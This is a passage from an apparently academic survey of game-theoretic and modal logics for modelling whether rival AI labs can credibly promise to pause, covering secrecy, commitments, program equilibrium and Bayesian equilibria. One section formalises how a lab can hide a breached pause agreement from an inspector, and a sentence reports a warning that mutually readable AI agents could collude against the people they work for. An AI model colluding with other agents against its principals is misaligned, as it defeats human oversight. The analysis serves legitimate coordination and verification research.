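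B might also infer the danger from A's interests. If there is no danger, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. A lab that cared only about its payoffs would then not pause, though it might send a false warning. A pause that B sees before choosing is therefore better evidence of danger than a message, but payoffs play no part in the operator [C]_I.

Naumov and Yuan prove that their axioms for this logic are complete. The central one describes how coalitions combine their powers:

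[C]_I(φ → ψ) → ([D]_{I,C} φ → [C,D]_I ψ), where C, D and I have no members in common.

For example, by pausing, A can ensure that both labs pause if their actions match. If B learns A's action in advance, B can ensure that their actions match. Together, A and B can therefore ensure that both pause. This conclusion doesn't require intelligence about A, because A is now a member of the coalition.

The formula [B]_A φ has the same value whether or not A knows that B is watching, but in the Atlantic that knowledge made a great difference. According to Naumov and Yuan's account, each side could read the other's messages for long periods between 1941 and 1943, but never at the same time until May 1943. Until then, neither side saw evidence in the enemy's messages that its own code was insecure. In May 1943 the British could read German messages while the Germans were still reading theirs, so the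 British discovered the leak and changed their cipher. A modeller who wants a rival to react in this way has to separately add the rival's knowledge that it is being watched.

### Measuring what a rival can work out

A developer may want to keep a rival uncertain without caring whether the rival is completely ignorant. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* extends ATL with an operator for degrees of uncertainty. If an agent's observations leave n possible combinations of truth values for a set of formulas, its uncertainty about the set is log₂ n bits, known as the *Hartley measure*. The formula H_B^{≥m} β means that B's uncertainty about the set β is at least m bits.

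The operator can express both B's ability to learn about the danger and A's ability to hide it. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F H_B^{=0}{danger} means that B can make sure it eventually finds out whether there is danger. This is false at d, because B can never tell from its observations. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X H_B^{≥1}{danger} means that A can keep B fully uncertain in the next state about whether there is danger. This is true at d.

The measure is most useful when several facts are at stake. Suppose a voter answers two referendum questions, and a coercer knows that both answers were the same but not whether they were yes or no. The coercer knows neither answer, so a test of each one separately finds no leak. But only two of the four combinations remain possible, so the coercer has one bit of uncertainty instead of two. The following formula requires the full two bits, where v is the voter and c the coercer:

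⟨⟨v⟩⟩F(voted ∧ H_c^{≥2}{yes₁, yes₂})

Something similar happens in a version of the two-lab model where B cannot see A's choice. B has two bits of uncertainty about the set {danger, paused_A}. If the model contains only outcomes where A followed the careful rule, B has one bit of uncertainty. B still knows neither fact, but if it learns one, it can infer the other.

ATL with ordinary knowledge operators can express everything that the new logic can, and model checking has the same complexity for both. The new logic's advantage is that some formulas with H are exponentially shorter than any equivalent with K. But like the knowledge operator, the measure ignores how likely each possibility is.

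### Acting without a rival finding out

Computer scientists call a secret *opaque* if an observer never becomes certain of it. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, express this with an operator for "now or at some earlier time", written P here:

G ¬K_B P secret

The formula can still be true if B later learns that the secret event did *not* happen. The two-sided version, G ¬(K_B P secret ∨ K_B ¬P secret), also rules this out.

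Even the one-sided version creates a problem for honest developers. Suppose the secret event is A's breach of an agreement to pause. Opacity requires every history with a breach to look to B like some history without one. Since B cannot tell the two apart, if A can hide a breach, there is also a history in which A complies and B cannot know it.

An inspector wants the opposite of opacity, which Bollig and colleagues call *diagnosis*. It requires that whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows within D steps that it has occurred. In the two-lab model, B cannot diagnose exposure for any D, because it can never tell dCC from nCC. If a system has several observers, diagnosis can require only that at least one of them detect each fault. The formulas for opacity and diagnosis belong to a larger class, in which no agent's knowledge is nested inside another's. For observers with perfect recall,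 checking a formula of that class can take memory exponential in the size of the problem, but the hard cases that Bollig and colleagues construct use much more elaborate formulas than these.

To express that A can pursue a goal g without B learning that A has achieved it, we put the goal and the secrecy condition under the same strategy operator:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F g ∧ G ¬K_B P g)

Two separate operators, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F g ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬K_B P g, would again let A use a different strategy for each half.

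In the two-lab model, let g be *exposed*. The formula is then true at d, because if A continues, both labs are exposed to the hazard whatever B does, and B never knows that they are exposed. B sees that A has continued but considers it possible that there was no danger.

This secrecy might depend, like the weak encryption method, on B's ignorance of A's strategy. Huang and van der Meyden show how to express ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in their logic, so we can combine it with their operator for what B could deduce if it knew the strategy:

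⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(exposed ∧ ¬D_{B,σ(A)} exposed)

This is also true at d, because A can follow the strategy "always continue". Even if B knows that strategy, B learns nothing about the danger from seeing A continue.

The careful rule gives no such protection. If a strategy prescribes different actions at d and n, a rival that knows the strategy and sees the action can tell whether there is danger. To keep its evidence secret from such a rival, A would have to do the same thing whether or not there was danger.

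## How can a promise to pause be expressed?

A rival that knows A's rule can learn something from A's pause only if A keeps to the rule. Ordinary ATL cannot express that A will keep to it. The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ fixes a strategy for A, but another strategy operator within its scope releases A from that strategy and lets A choose again.

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, give the example of an agent, *a*, that at the start can wait or take a shared resource. If it takes the resource, it controls it for one step and never again. Let *p* mean that *a* controls the resource. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p seems to mean that *a* can keep the resource permanently within reach. In ATL it is true at the start, because *a* can wait forever and at every step could still take the resource instead. But an agent that follows this plan never gets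 the resource. Similarly, a lab's claim that "we can always pause" may be true even if the lab never pauses.

In the three-state model, a safe stop requires two consecutive rounds of joint pausing. Suppose A promises to pause in every round. B should then be able to complete the stop without further help, which is naturally written as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F stopped. In ATL, however, this formula is false at state 0. Whatever A does in the first round, the operator ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ then drops A's strategy, so A might continue instead of pausing.

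### Strategies that stay in force

Ågotnes and colleagues keep ATL's formulas but make the strategies *irrevocable*. To evaluate ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ, a program takes these steps:

1. Pick a strategy for each member of C.
2. Delete every action of theirs that the strategy does not prescribe.
3. Evaluate γ, including any strategy operators inside it, in the trimmed model.

The formula is true if some choice in the first step makes γ true on every remaining path. If A's strategy is to pause in every state, the trimmed model contains only transitions on which A pauses. B can then reach state 2 by pausing too, which B could not ensure while A had the option not to pause. So ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F stopped is true at state 0.

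Memory matters more under irrevocable strategies than in ATL. In the resource example, the plan "wait once, then take the resource" requires two different actions in the same state, so under irrevocable strategies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true if a has memory and false otherwise. In ATL it is true either way. A promise to pause from a certain date likewise requires either a lab that remembers how much time has passed or a model whose states record the date.

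The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means only that A has some strategy worth committing to, while a real promise specifies the strategy. Ågotnes and colleagues compare their logic with an earlier one, counterfactual ATL, which has names for strategies and a formula for "if agent i committed itself to strategy σ, φ would hold". They also mention strategies that bind an agent only until it reaches its goal, which would suit a temporary pause.

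Laroussinie and Markey's *Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013) studies a less drastic repair. A *strategy context* is a list of the strategies currently in force. A strategy operator for coalition C adds strategies for C's members to the list, replacing any they already had, and leaves everyone else's in force. A separate operator releases agents from their strategies. A's promise therefore stays in force when the formula goes on to describe what B can do, but A can still replace it. The following table shows the difference at state 0 of the three-state model.

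| Formula | In words | ATL | Strategy contexts | Irrevocable strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ⟨⟨B⟩⟩F stopped | A can adopt a strategy that lets B complete the stop | false | true | true |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (⟨⟨B⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬stopped) | A can do this and still be able to prevent the stop | false | true | false |

The second formula describes a standing policy that B can rely on until A changes it. Strategy Logic (SL) can express such a policy too, because the binding (A, x) stays in force until the formula assigns A another strategy.

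This precision makes checking harder. The worst-case running time for strategy contexts and for full SL outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials as formulas contain more nested strategy operators. Laroussinie and Markey also consider the designer's problem of deciding whether at least one game satisfies a given formula. No algorithm can do this in general, but one exists if the number of actions has a fixed limit, as it does for labs that can only pause or continue.

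If agents have imperfect information and perfect recall, the order of their commitments also matters. Berthon and colleagues proved that checking formulas with strategy contexts is decidable if each agent sees at least as much as the agents whose strategies come before its own in the nesting. In a longer game where A sees the danger and B does not, their theorem covers a promise by B to which A responds, but not the reverse.

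### Promises that an agent can break

An irrevocable strategy removes the option of breaking the promise, whereas most promises leave that option open. The computer scientist Munindar Singh treats a *social commitment* as a relation with four parts: a debtor, who makes the promise; a creditor, to whom the debtor makes it; a condition; and a content. A's promise to B to pause if B pauses is

Commit(A, B, paused_B, paused_A).

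Once the condition holds, the debtor owes the content and either keeps the promise or breaks it. The creditor can also release the debtor. The debtor can cancel the promise, but the creditor may then have grounds for complaint. In the two-lab model, A has kept its promise at dPP and broken it at dCP. At dCC, A owes nothing because B has not paused.

Jamal Bentahar, Mohamed El-Menshawy and colleagues developed model-checking versions of this idea. Their truth condition for commitment is much like the one for knowledge. The debtor is committed to φ if φ holds at every state linked to the present one by a special relation between debtor and creditor. Another operator expresses that the debtor has fulfilled the commitment. A program can then check whether A pauses on every path where it owes a pause. In the two-lab model, the path from d to dCP is a counterexample.

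A can at least make sure that it keeps its word, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X (paused_B → paused_A) is true at d. But because the labs choose at the same time, A can guarantee this only by pausing. A lab determined never to break its conditional promise therefore has to act as if it had promised to pause unconditionally.

STIT logic, which the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in the 1980s, can help show who was responsible when a promise fails. It has an operator for "agent i sees to it that φ". In its *deliberative* version, this is true if i's present choice guarantees φ and φ was not inevitable. If both labs continue under danger, each sees to it that they are exposed, because its choice guarantees exposure whatever the other does. If A pauses and B continues, only B sees to it that they are exposed. If both pause, neither lab alone sees to it that they are safe, but together they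 do. STIT's operator describes what agents are doing rather than what they could do, which is what ATL's operator describes. *Embedding ATL in STIT Logic* translates ATL into part of a version of STIT.

### When a promise changes the rival's choice

None of these logics implies that B will respond well to A's promise, because that depends on the payoffs. Suppose the danger is common knowledge and A moves first, visibly and irrevocably. B does best by matching A's choice, so A gets 3 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A therefore pauses, B does the same, and both get 3.

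A mere announcement would be weaker, because B cannot infer from A's words alone that A will pause. Even a lab that means to continue would like its rival to pause, since it would then get 2 instead of 1. If A's promise is honest, though, A has no reason to go back on it once B has paused, because A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing.

A visible first move can work even if only A sees the danger. Suppose B knows that A follows the careful rule, and B copies A's move. Each lab then gets 3, whether or not there is danger. A has no reason to mislead B, because B would copy the misleading move and A would get less than 3. A would get 2 by pausing when there was no danger, and 1 by continuing when there was.

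If the danger is again common knowledge, but a lab that continues alone gets 4 instead of 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If A irrevocably pauses, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, so B continues and A gets 0. A does better by making a binding promise that it will pause if and only if B pauses. B then gets 3 if it pauses, because A pauses too, and 1 if it continues, because A also continues, so B pauses.

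| A's binding promise | Original payoffs under danger: B's reply, then payoffs to A and B | Prisoner's dilemma: B's reply, then payoffs to A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "I will pause" | pause; 3, 3 | continue; 0, 4 |
| "I will pause if and only if you do" | pause; 3, 3 | pause; 3, 3 |
| "I will continue" | continue; 1, 1 | continue; 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the conditional promise has to be binding, because once B has paused, A gets 4 by breaking its promise and only 3 by keeping it. A also needs to see what B does before acting, or use something like the matching device described earlier, which pauses A's work if B pauses in the same round.

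### Two conditional promises at once

If two labs each promise to pause if and only if the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or both continue, so the promises do not settle what happens. Other pairs of promises cannot both be kept, such as when A promises to do the same as B and B promises to do the opposite of A. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, raise this problem about earlier work that used model checking to look for combinations of actions that satisfy every such condition. In many interesting cases, there are several such combinations or none.

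A legal agreement can avoid the problem by taking effect only when both labs have signed. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma such an agreement would bind both labs to pause, and that both would continue without it. If the rival signs, a lab gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If the rival refuses, the lab gets 1 either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, but this assumes that someone can enforce the agreement.

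Game theorists have found another solution for games played by computer programs. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, pauses if and only if the rival's source code is identical to its own. Two copies of it therefore pause. A player who submits anything else against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot continues. CliqueBot is safe but too strict, because it continues even against a program that behaves identically but has one more space in its code.

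A more flexible program could run the rival's code to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. One solution is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the chain eventually ends. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), supporters of this method consider it more robust than that of Barasz and colleagues, which replaces simulation with proof.

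### Pausing when there is a proof that the rival will pause

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. In the pause game, FairBot searches for a proof that its rival will pause. It pauses if it finds one and otherwise continues. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never pauses alone, because it pauses only when it has proved that its rival will pause.

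It is less obvious that two FairBots will pause. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, which is waiting in turn. The argument that they do pause uses *provability logic*, in which □φ means "PA has a proof of φ". It rests on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955:

If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The condition is more demanding than it looks because, by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ. This holds even if we believe that whatever PA proves is true.

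Let p_A mean that A's program pauses against B's, and p_B that B's pauses against A's.

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □p_B → p_A and □p_A → p_B.
2. It follows that (□p_A ∧ □p_B) → (p_A ∧ p_B).
3. Any proof of p_A ∧ p_B also yields a proof of each part, so □(p_A ∧ p_B) → (□p_A ∧ □p_B).
4. Lines 2 and 3 give □(p_A ∧ p_B) → (p_A ∧ p_B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p_A ∧ p_B.

A proof that both programs pause therefore exists. Each program finds such a proof if it searches long enough, and pauses.

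Löb's theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. For any φ, logicians can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → φ ("if this sentence has a proof, then φ").

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then PA also proves □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can check the proof of L, so it proves □L as well, and therefore φ.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
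4. Add the theorem's condition, □φ → φ. PA now proves □L → φ.
5. But that is equivalent to L, so PA proves L, and hence □L.
6. Lines 4 and 5 give φ.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose each program instead *continues* if it can prove that its rival will continue, and otherwise pauses. The same five steps, with "continues" in place of "pauses", show that both programs continue, even though pausing is the default. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots cooperate because their rule requires a proof before they cooperate.

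The two FairBots don't need identical code. They can use different programming languages and even, within limits, different systems of axioms. According to Levine, Andrew Critch showed that two copies of a version that searches only proofs up to a certain length will cooperate if the limit is high enough, though how high is still an open problem. Other researchers have since checked cooperation of this kind with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

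FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 4 instead of 3 against a lab that always pauses. With the original payoffs under danger, it gets 2 instead of 3, so the extra test would do harm there.

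### Companies are not programs

In a program equilibrium, the text that a rival reads must determine what the player does. No published policy determines what a company will do, because its decisions depend on people, who may disagree, leave or change their minds. Levine similarly argues that people in general have only partial access to one another's intentions, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible.

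A developer could hand part of the decision to a program. For example, software might control a computing cluster and stop training runs there as long as a rival's cluster ran matching software and had stopped too. Each lab could inspect the code, and perhaps prove that it worked. But the labs would still need another way to know that the software actually controlled the cluster and that no training was happening elsewhere.

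Program games are a better fit for AI agents that deal with each other directly, and Levine considers them a natural model for such agents. He also warns that agents that can read each other could collude against the people they work for.

### Changing the rules

A law or an enforceable contract changes which actions are available to a developer. Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* that ATL, SL and related logics need operators for such changes. These logics currently describe a fixed model, so they cannot express a claim such as "the system is safe now and will still be safe after this upgrade". In one of their examples, Anna and Brita exchange assets through a contract that runs as software. At first, once both have deposited their assets, Anna can ensure that the exchange goes through. The designers then add an option to reject the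 exchange, which lets Brita block it, so Anna loses her guarantee. Adding a withdrawal clause to a pause agreement would have the same effect.

In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin and colleagues define operators that grant and revoke actions. The formula [χ : α → C]⁻ψ means that ψ is true once the members of C have lost action α in every state where χ holds. Replacing the minus sign with a plus grants the action instead. If a removal would leave an agent with no actions, that agent keeps all of its actions.

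With perfect information, these formulas have the following values at d in the two-lab model:

| Formula | In words | Value |
|---|---|---|
| [danger : continue → A,B]⁻ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬exposed | if neither lab may continue under danger, they are sure to avoid the hazard | true |
| [danger : continue → A]⁻ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X ¬exposed | if only A is under the ban, B can make sure that they avoid it | true |
| [danger : continue → A]⁻ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬behind_A | if only A is under the ban, A can still avoid falling behind | false |

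A ban on one lab thus has the same effect as that lab's irrevocable promise to pause when there is danger. But a rule can remove one option and leave several others, whereas a strategy prescribes a single action in each situation.

When agents have imperfect information, changing the rules can change what they know. Galimullin and colleagues assume that agents always know which actions they have. If a rule takes away B's option to continue whenever there is danger, B learns of the danger at d by losing the option, so the update makes K_B danger true there. If the rule applies only to A, B learns of the danger only if the update also informs B whether the rule's condition holds. The formula therefore lists the agents that the update informs. Somebody has to apply the rule, and if that is a regulator, it must be able to see the danger too.

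With perfect information, checking the effects of a given change takes polynomial time, as in ATL. Finding a change of limited size that achieves a given goal is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method.

The operators do not express who has the power to change the rules. A formula can remove an action from A and later restore it, but the formula is the same whether A restored the action on its own or needed the consent of a rival, a regulator or a court. To represent this difference, which is crucial for a promise, the modeller has to make amending the rules an action in the model and specify which agents can take it.

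### Two real promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

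The old pledge corresponds better to a strategy context than to an irrevocable strategy, because it stood until Anthropic replaced it with another policy. It was also a social commitment with a clear debtor, condition and content but no clear creditor. If the creditor was the public, nobody could release Anthropic from the promise or insist that the company keep it. In Singh's terms, Anthropic cancelled the commitment rather than broke it.

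If two labs both adopted the old rule, both would pause if neither had adequate safeguards. Under the new rule, each may continue unless it has a significant lead, and two labs cannot both be well ahead of each other. The new rule therefore never requires them to pause together, even if the danger is common knowledge. A promise to pause if and only if the rival does would protect a lab from falling behind while still allowing a joint pause.

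The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a promise by several developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan (2026) writes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

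The accord is also a social commitment, with the signatories as debtors and, arguably, the US government as creditor, but they promise controls and audits rather than a pause. Because the accord is voluntary, signatories keep the option to continue, so it is neither an irrevocable strategy nor a change to the rules of the two-lab model. Each lab can still continue under danger, and neither can prevent the exposure alone. Gan also predicts, from an economic model, that the accord will not slow the race.

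The audits could still change what the developers know if an auditor's findings about one developer reached the others. Those findings might provide evidence of danger, or of a pause, that a conditional promise could depend on. The developers would have to make that promise separately.

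## Can these logics say what developers have reason to do?

An auditor's finding or a rival's promise changes what a developer does only if the developer then does better by acting differently. None of the formulas so far compares one payoff with another. Game theory makes the comparison through the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no single agent gains by departing alone. If u_i(s) is agent i's payoff when the agents follow the strategies s = (s₁, …, s_n), then s is a Nash equilibrium when

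u_i(s) ≥ u_i(s with t in place of s_i)

for every agent i and every strategy t that i could follow instead.

Suppose it is common knowledge that there is danger in the two-lab model. Each lab then does best by matching its rival, so there are two *pure* equilibria, in which neither lab leaves its choice to chance. Both labs pause in one, and both continue in the other. If only one lab pauses, either lab would gain 1 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. There is also a third equilibrium, in which each lab pauses with probability one half. It gives each lab 1.5 on average and exposes them to the danger three times in four.

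### Equilibrium as a formula

Strategy Logic (SL) can state that an equilibrium exists if each agent has a yes-or-no goal. Call the labs' goals γ_A and γ_B. For two labs, the formula that Mogavero and colleagues give becomes:

∃x ∃z (A, x)(B, z) ((∃y (A, y) γ_A → γ_A) ∧ (∃y (B, y) γ_B → γ_B))

Part by part, it reads:

- ∃x ∃z (A, x)(B, z): "There are strategies x and z such that, when A follows x and B follows z,
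- ∃y (A, y) γ_A → γ_A: if A could reach its goal by switching to some strategy y, A already reaches it,
- ∃y (B, y) γ_B → γ_B: and if B could reach its goal by switching, B already reaches it."

The inner binding (A, y) replaces A's strategy and leaves B's in force, which is what "departing alone" means. ATL* cannot express this.

Let both labs have the goal X ¬exposed. The formula is then true at d, and the equilibria are the same two as before. When both labs continue, neither reaches its goal, but neither could reach it alone.

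Other goals give different results, because a yes-or-no goal sorts four payoffs into only two groups.

| Goal of each lab | Equilibria at d |
|---|---|
| a payoff of at least 1 | both pause; both continue |
| a payoff of at least 2 | all four outcomes |
| a payoff of at least 3 | both pause; both continue |

With the goal "at least 2", a lab that pauses alone gets 0 and could get 1 by continuing, but the formula does not count this gain because both payoffs miss the goal. The same error can occur in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone continuer gets 4. There, the goal "at least 3" makes the joint pause an equilibrium even though each lab would gain by continuing alone.

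Mogavero and colleagues also define a *stability profile*, in which no agent can spoil another's success without changing its own result. With the original payoffs and the goal "at least 2", the joint pause fails this test because A could continue, still get 2 and leave B with 0. The only equilibrium that passes is the one where both continue.

Huang and van der Meyden avoid the problem by turning the payoffs into atomic propositions, such as u_A = 3, and adding propositions that put the possible payoffs in order. Let U_A(v) stand for X (u_A = v). A's strategy is a best response to B's, with payoff v, if

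U_A(v) ∧ K_{σ(B)} ⋀_{v′} (U_A(v′) → v′ ≤ v)

The operator K_{σ(B)} keeps B's strategy fixed and lets everything else vary. The formula therefore means that A gets v and could get no more against B's strategy. In an equilibrium, the corresponding formula holds for both labs. This version compares payoffs correctly, but Huang and van der Meyden define it for games in which every player has perfect information.

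### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium?

Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rational Verification*, argue that ordinary model checking misses much of what matters about agents with aims of their own. On the auction site eBay, for example, many bidders wait until the last moment before the deadline. A model that contains the bidders' options but not their aims allows this behaviour along with countless others, and gives no reason to expect it. Rational verification instead checks whether a temporal property φ holds in some or in all equilibria of a system. Its two main questions are:

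- *E-Nash*: does φ hold on the path of at least one equilibrium?
- *A-Nash*: does φ hold on the path of every equilibrium?

When the danger is common knowledge, X ¬exposed holds at d in at least one equilibrium but not all, so the labs can either avoid the hazard or stay exposed without either acting against its interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, both labs continue in the only equilibrium, so they stay exposed. The ATL formula ⟨⟨A,B⟩⟩X ¬exposed is nevertheless true in both games.

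A-Nash asks whether a property holds in every equilibrium, so the answer is trivially yes when there are no equilibria. Suppose lab A wants the two labs' choices to match and lab B wants them to differ. Whatever the outcome, one lab would rather switch, so there is no pure equilibrium and the answer is yes for every property. Abate and colleagues therefore also ask whether the system has an equilibrium at all.

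### When only one lab sees the danger

Game theorists call an agent's private information its *type*. In the two-lab model, A has two possible types, depending on whether it has seen danger. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each type of each agent does as well as it can on average, given the other agents' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

Suppose the probability of danger is 1/2 and both labs know this. B must choose one action for both cases, while A has four possible rules. The table gives the expected payoffs, with A's first.

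| A's rule | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| always pause | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 3 |
| pause only under danger (the careful rule) | 3.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| pause only without danger | 2, 1 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| always continue | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In every row, B does better by continuing. A can work this out, and it would get 0 by pausing alone, so it continues too, even when it sees danger. Both labs always continuing is the only equilibrium. The answer to E-Nash for X ¬exposed at d is therefore no, although A knows of the danger and both labs would prefer a joint pause. Each lab gets 2 on average, compared with 3 if both paused under danger and continued otherwise.

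As calculated earlier, if A follows the careful rule, pausing is a best reply for B only when the probability of danger is at least 3/4. At those probabilities, A following the careful rule and B pausing form an equilibrium that avoids exposure. This equilibrium is bad for B, which gets 0 when there is no danger, while A gets 4. Both labs always continuing is also an equilibrium at every probability.

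Now suppose A can prove to B that there is danger. Once it does, the labs are again playing the game with common knowledge, where a joint pause is an equilibrium. A has a reason to disclose its proof, since it gets 3 if the joint pause follows and at most 1 if B continues. If A shows no proof, B can infer that A has none, and both continue. But disclosure does not guarantee a pause, because both labs continuing is still an equilibrium.

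The proof does not have to be perfect. Suppose an outside evaluator publicly warns of every danger but also gives a false alarm in a fraction f of the cases without danger. After a warning, the probability of danger is 1/(1 + f). If f is at most 1/3, this probability is at least 3/4, and B can reasonably pause.

A's own unverified warning is much weaker, because A gains from any false alarm that B believes. For the same reason, the joint strategy that made the labs able to respond correctly, in which A sends a true message and B acts on it, is not an equilibrium.

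Nor would a subtler code help when danger has a probability of 1/2:

1. Whatever A has seen, it does better if B is more likely to pause. A therefore sends whichever message makes a pause most likely.
2. In equilibrium, then, B must be equally likely to pause after every message that A uses.
3. The messages cannot all raise B's estimate of the danger. After at least one of them, the probability is still 1/2 or less, so B continues.
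4. B therefore continues after all of them.

With three or more labs, hidden information can make such questions impossible for any general algorithm to answer. Abate and colleagues report that rational verification is undecidable for one class of games in which three or more players each see only some of the facts, but decidable when there are only two players.

### Logics that carry numbers

An ordering of payoffs is enough when both labs see the danger, but not when B has to weigh one possibility against another. Suppose every 3 in the original payoff table became a 10 and every 4 became an 11. Both labs would rank the outcomes as before, yet B would be willing to pause against the careful rule at a probability of 5/9 instead of 3/4. To express B's decision, a logic needs payoff amounts and probabilities as well as an order.

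| Logic | What its numbers express | Private types |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ATL | a threshold on the probability of an outcome; no payoffs | yes, if it requires uniform strategies |
| Probabilistic ATL with rewards and equilibria | expected payoffs, with a threshold on their sum | no |
| Probabilistic Strategy Logic | expected payoffs | yes, with a probability for each type |
| ATL with mean-payoff guarantees | a threshold on the worst-case long-run average | no |
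| Quantitative Strategy Logic | a value for each formula, which allows an ordering of utilities | yes, in a version with knowledge operators |

In probabilistic ATL, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^{≥p} ψ means that C has a strategy that gives ψ a probability of at least p whatever the others do. To use it here, we can add a state *start* from which chance leads to d or n with equal probability. At start, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≥1/2} X X ¬exposed is true because half the time there is no danger to be exposed to, but A alone cannot guarantee a higher probability. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩^{≥p} X X (danger ↔ paused_B) is also true only for p up to 1/2, since B cannot see which case it is in. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses the logic to identify when a research rocket risks landing in a prohibited zone. The logic suits that problem because the uncertainty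 comes from the weather, which has no interests, unlike a rival lab.

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extend a version with rewards to players who have different goals. Their method looks for the equilibrium with the highest combined reward or probability. At d, we can ask whether the labs have an equilibrium with a combined payoff of at least 6:

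⟨⟨A:B⟩⟩_{max≥6} (payoff_A + payoff_B)

The answer is yes with the original payoffs and no in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only equilibrium gives a total of 2. But the query selects the best equilibrium, which amounts to assuming that the labs have already solved their coordination problem, so the answer should not be read as a forecast.

Probabilistic Strategy Logic comes closest to the calculation for B. Its formulas can do arithmetic with the probabilities that named strategies produce. If P_{x,z}(ψ) is the probability of ψ when A follows x and B follows z, B's expected payoff is a finite sum over the possible payoffs v:

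E_B(x, z) = Σ_v v · P_{x,z}(X X (u_B = v))

B has no reason to depart from z if E_B(x, z) ≥ E_B(x, z′) for every uniform strategy z′. When x is the careful rule, z is "pause" and the probability of danger is 1/2, this condition fails because it would require 1.5 ≥ 2.5. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) shows how to encode Bayesian Nash equilibrium in this logic. It relies on an earlier result that model checking is decidable for memoryless strategies, which are enough for labs that choose only once.

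The logic can also test strategies at different moments: before anyone learns anything (*ex ante*), once each agent knows its own type (*interim*), and once all the facts are known (*ex post*). If danger has a probability of 0.8, the combination of the careful rule and a pause by B passes the first two tests but fails the third, because B would regret its pause on learning that there had been no danger. The combination in which both labs always continue passes all three, since neither lab would ever wish it had paused alone.

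Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, takes a different approach, published in August 2026. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ means that one strategy of C ensures both the temporal property ψ and a condition Λ on long-run average payoffs. Each outcome state in the two-lab model loops forever, so a lab's long-run average is simply its payoff there. Three formulas at d show why the strategy has to be the same one:

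- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X paused_A is true, because A can pause.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{mp_A ≥ 1} ⊤ is true, because A can guarantee an average of at least 1 by continuing.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{mp_A ≥ 1} X paused_A is false, because A may get 0 if it pauses.

The last formula expresses the loss from a unilateral pause, which ordinary ATL could express only through labels such as behind_A. Its threshold is guaranteed against anything B might do, including actions that would hurt B, so it does not measure what A should expect. A long-run average also ignores losses over any finite period, however large. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) instead gives a requirement less weight the longer it takes to fulfil. This would suit a developer that cares most about its lead over the next year.

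### Rules that make honesty pay

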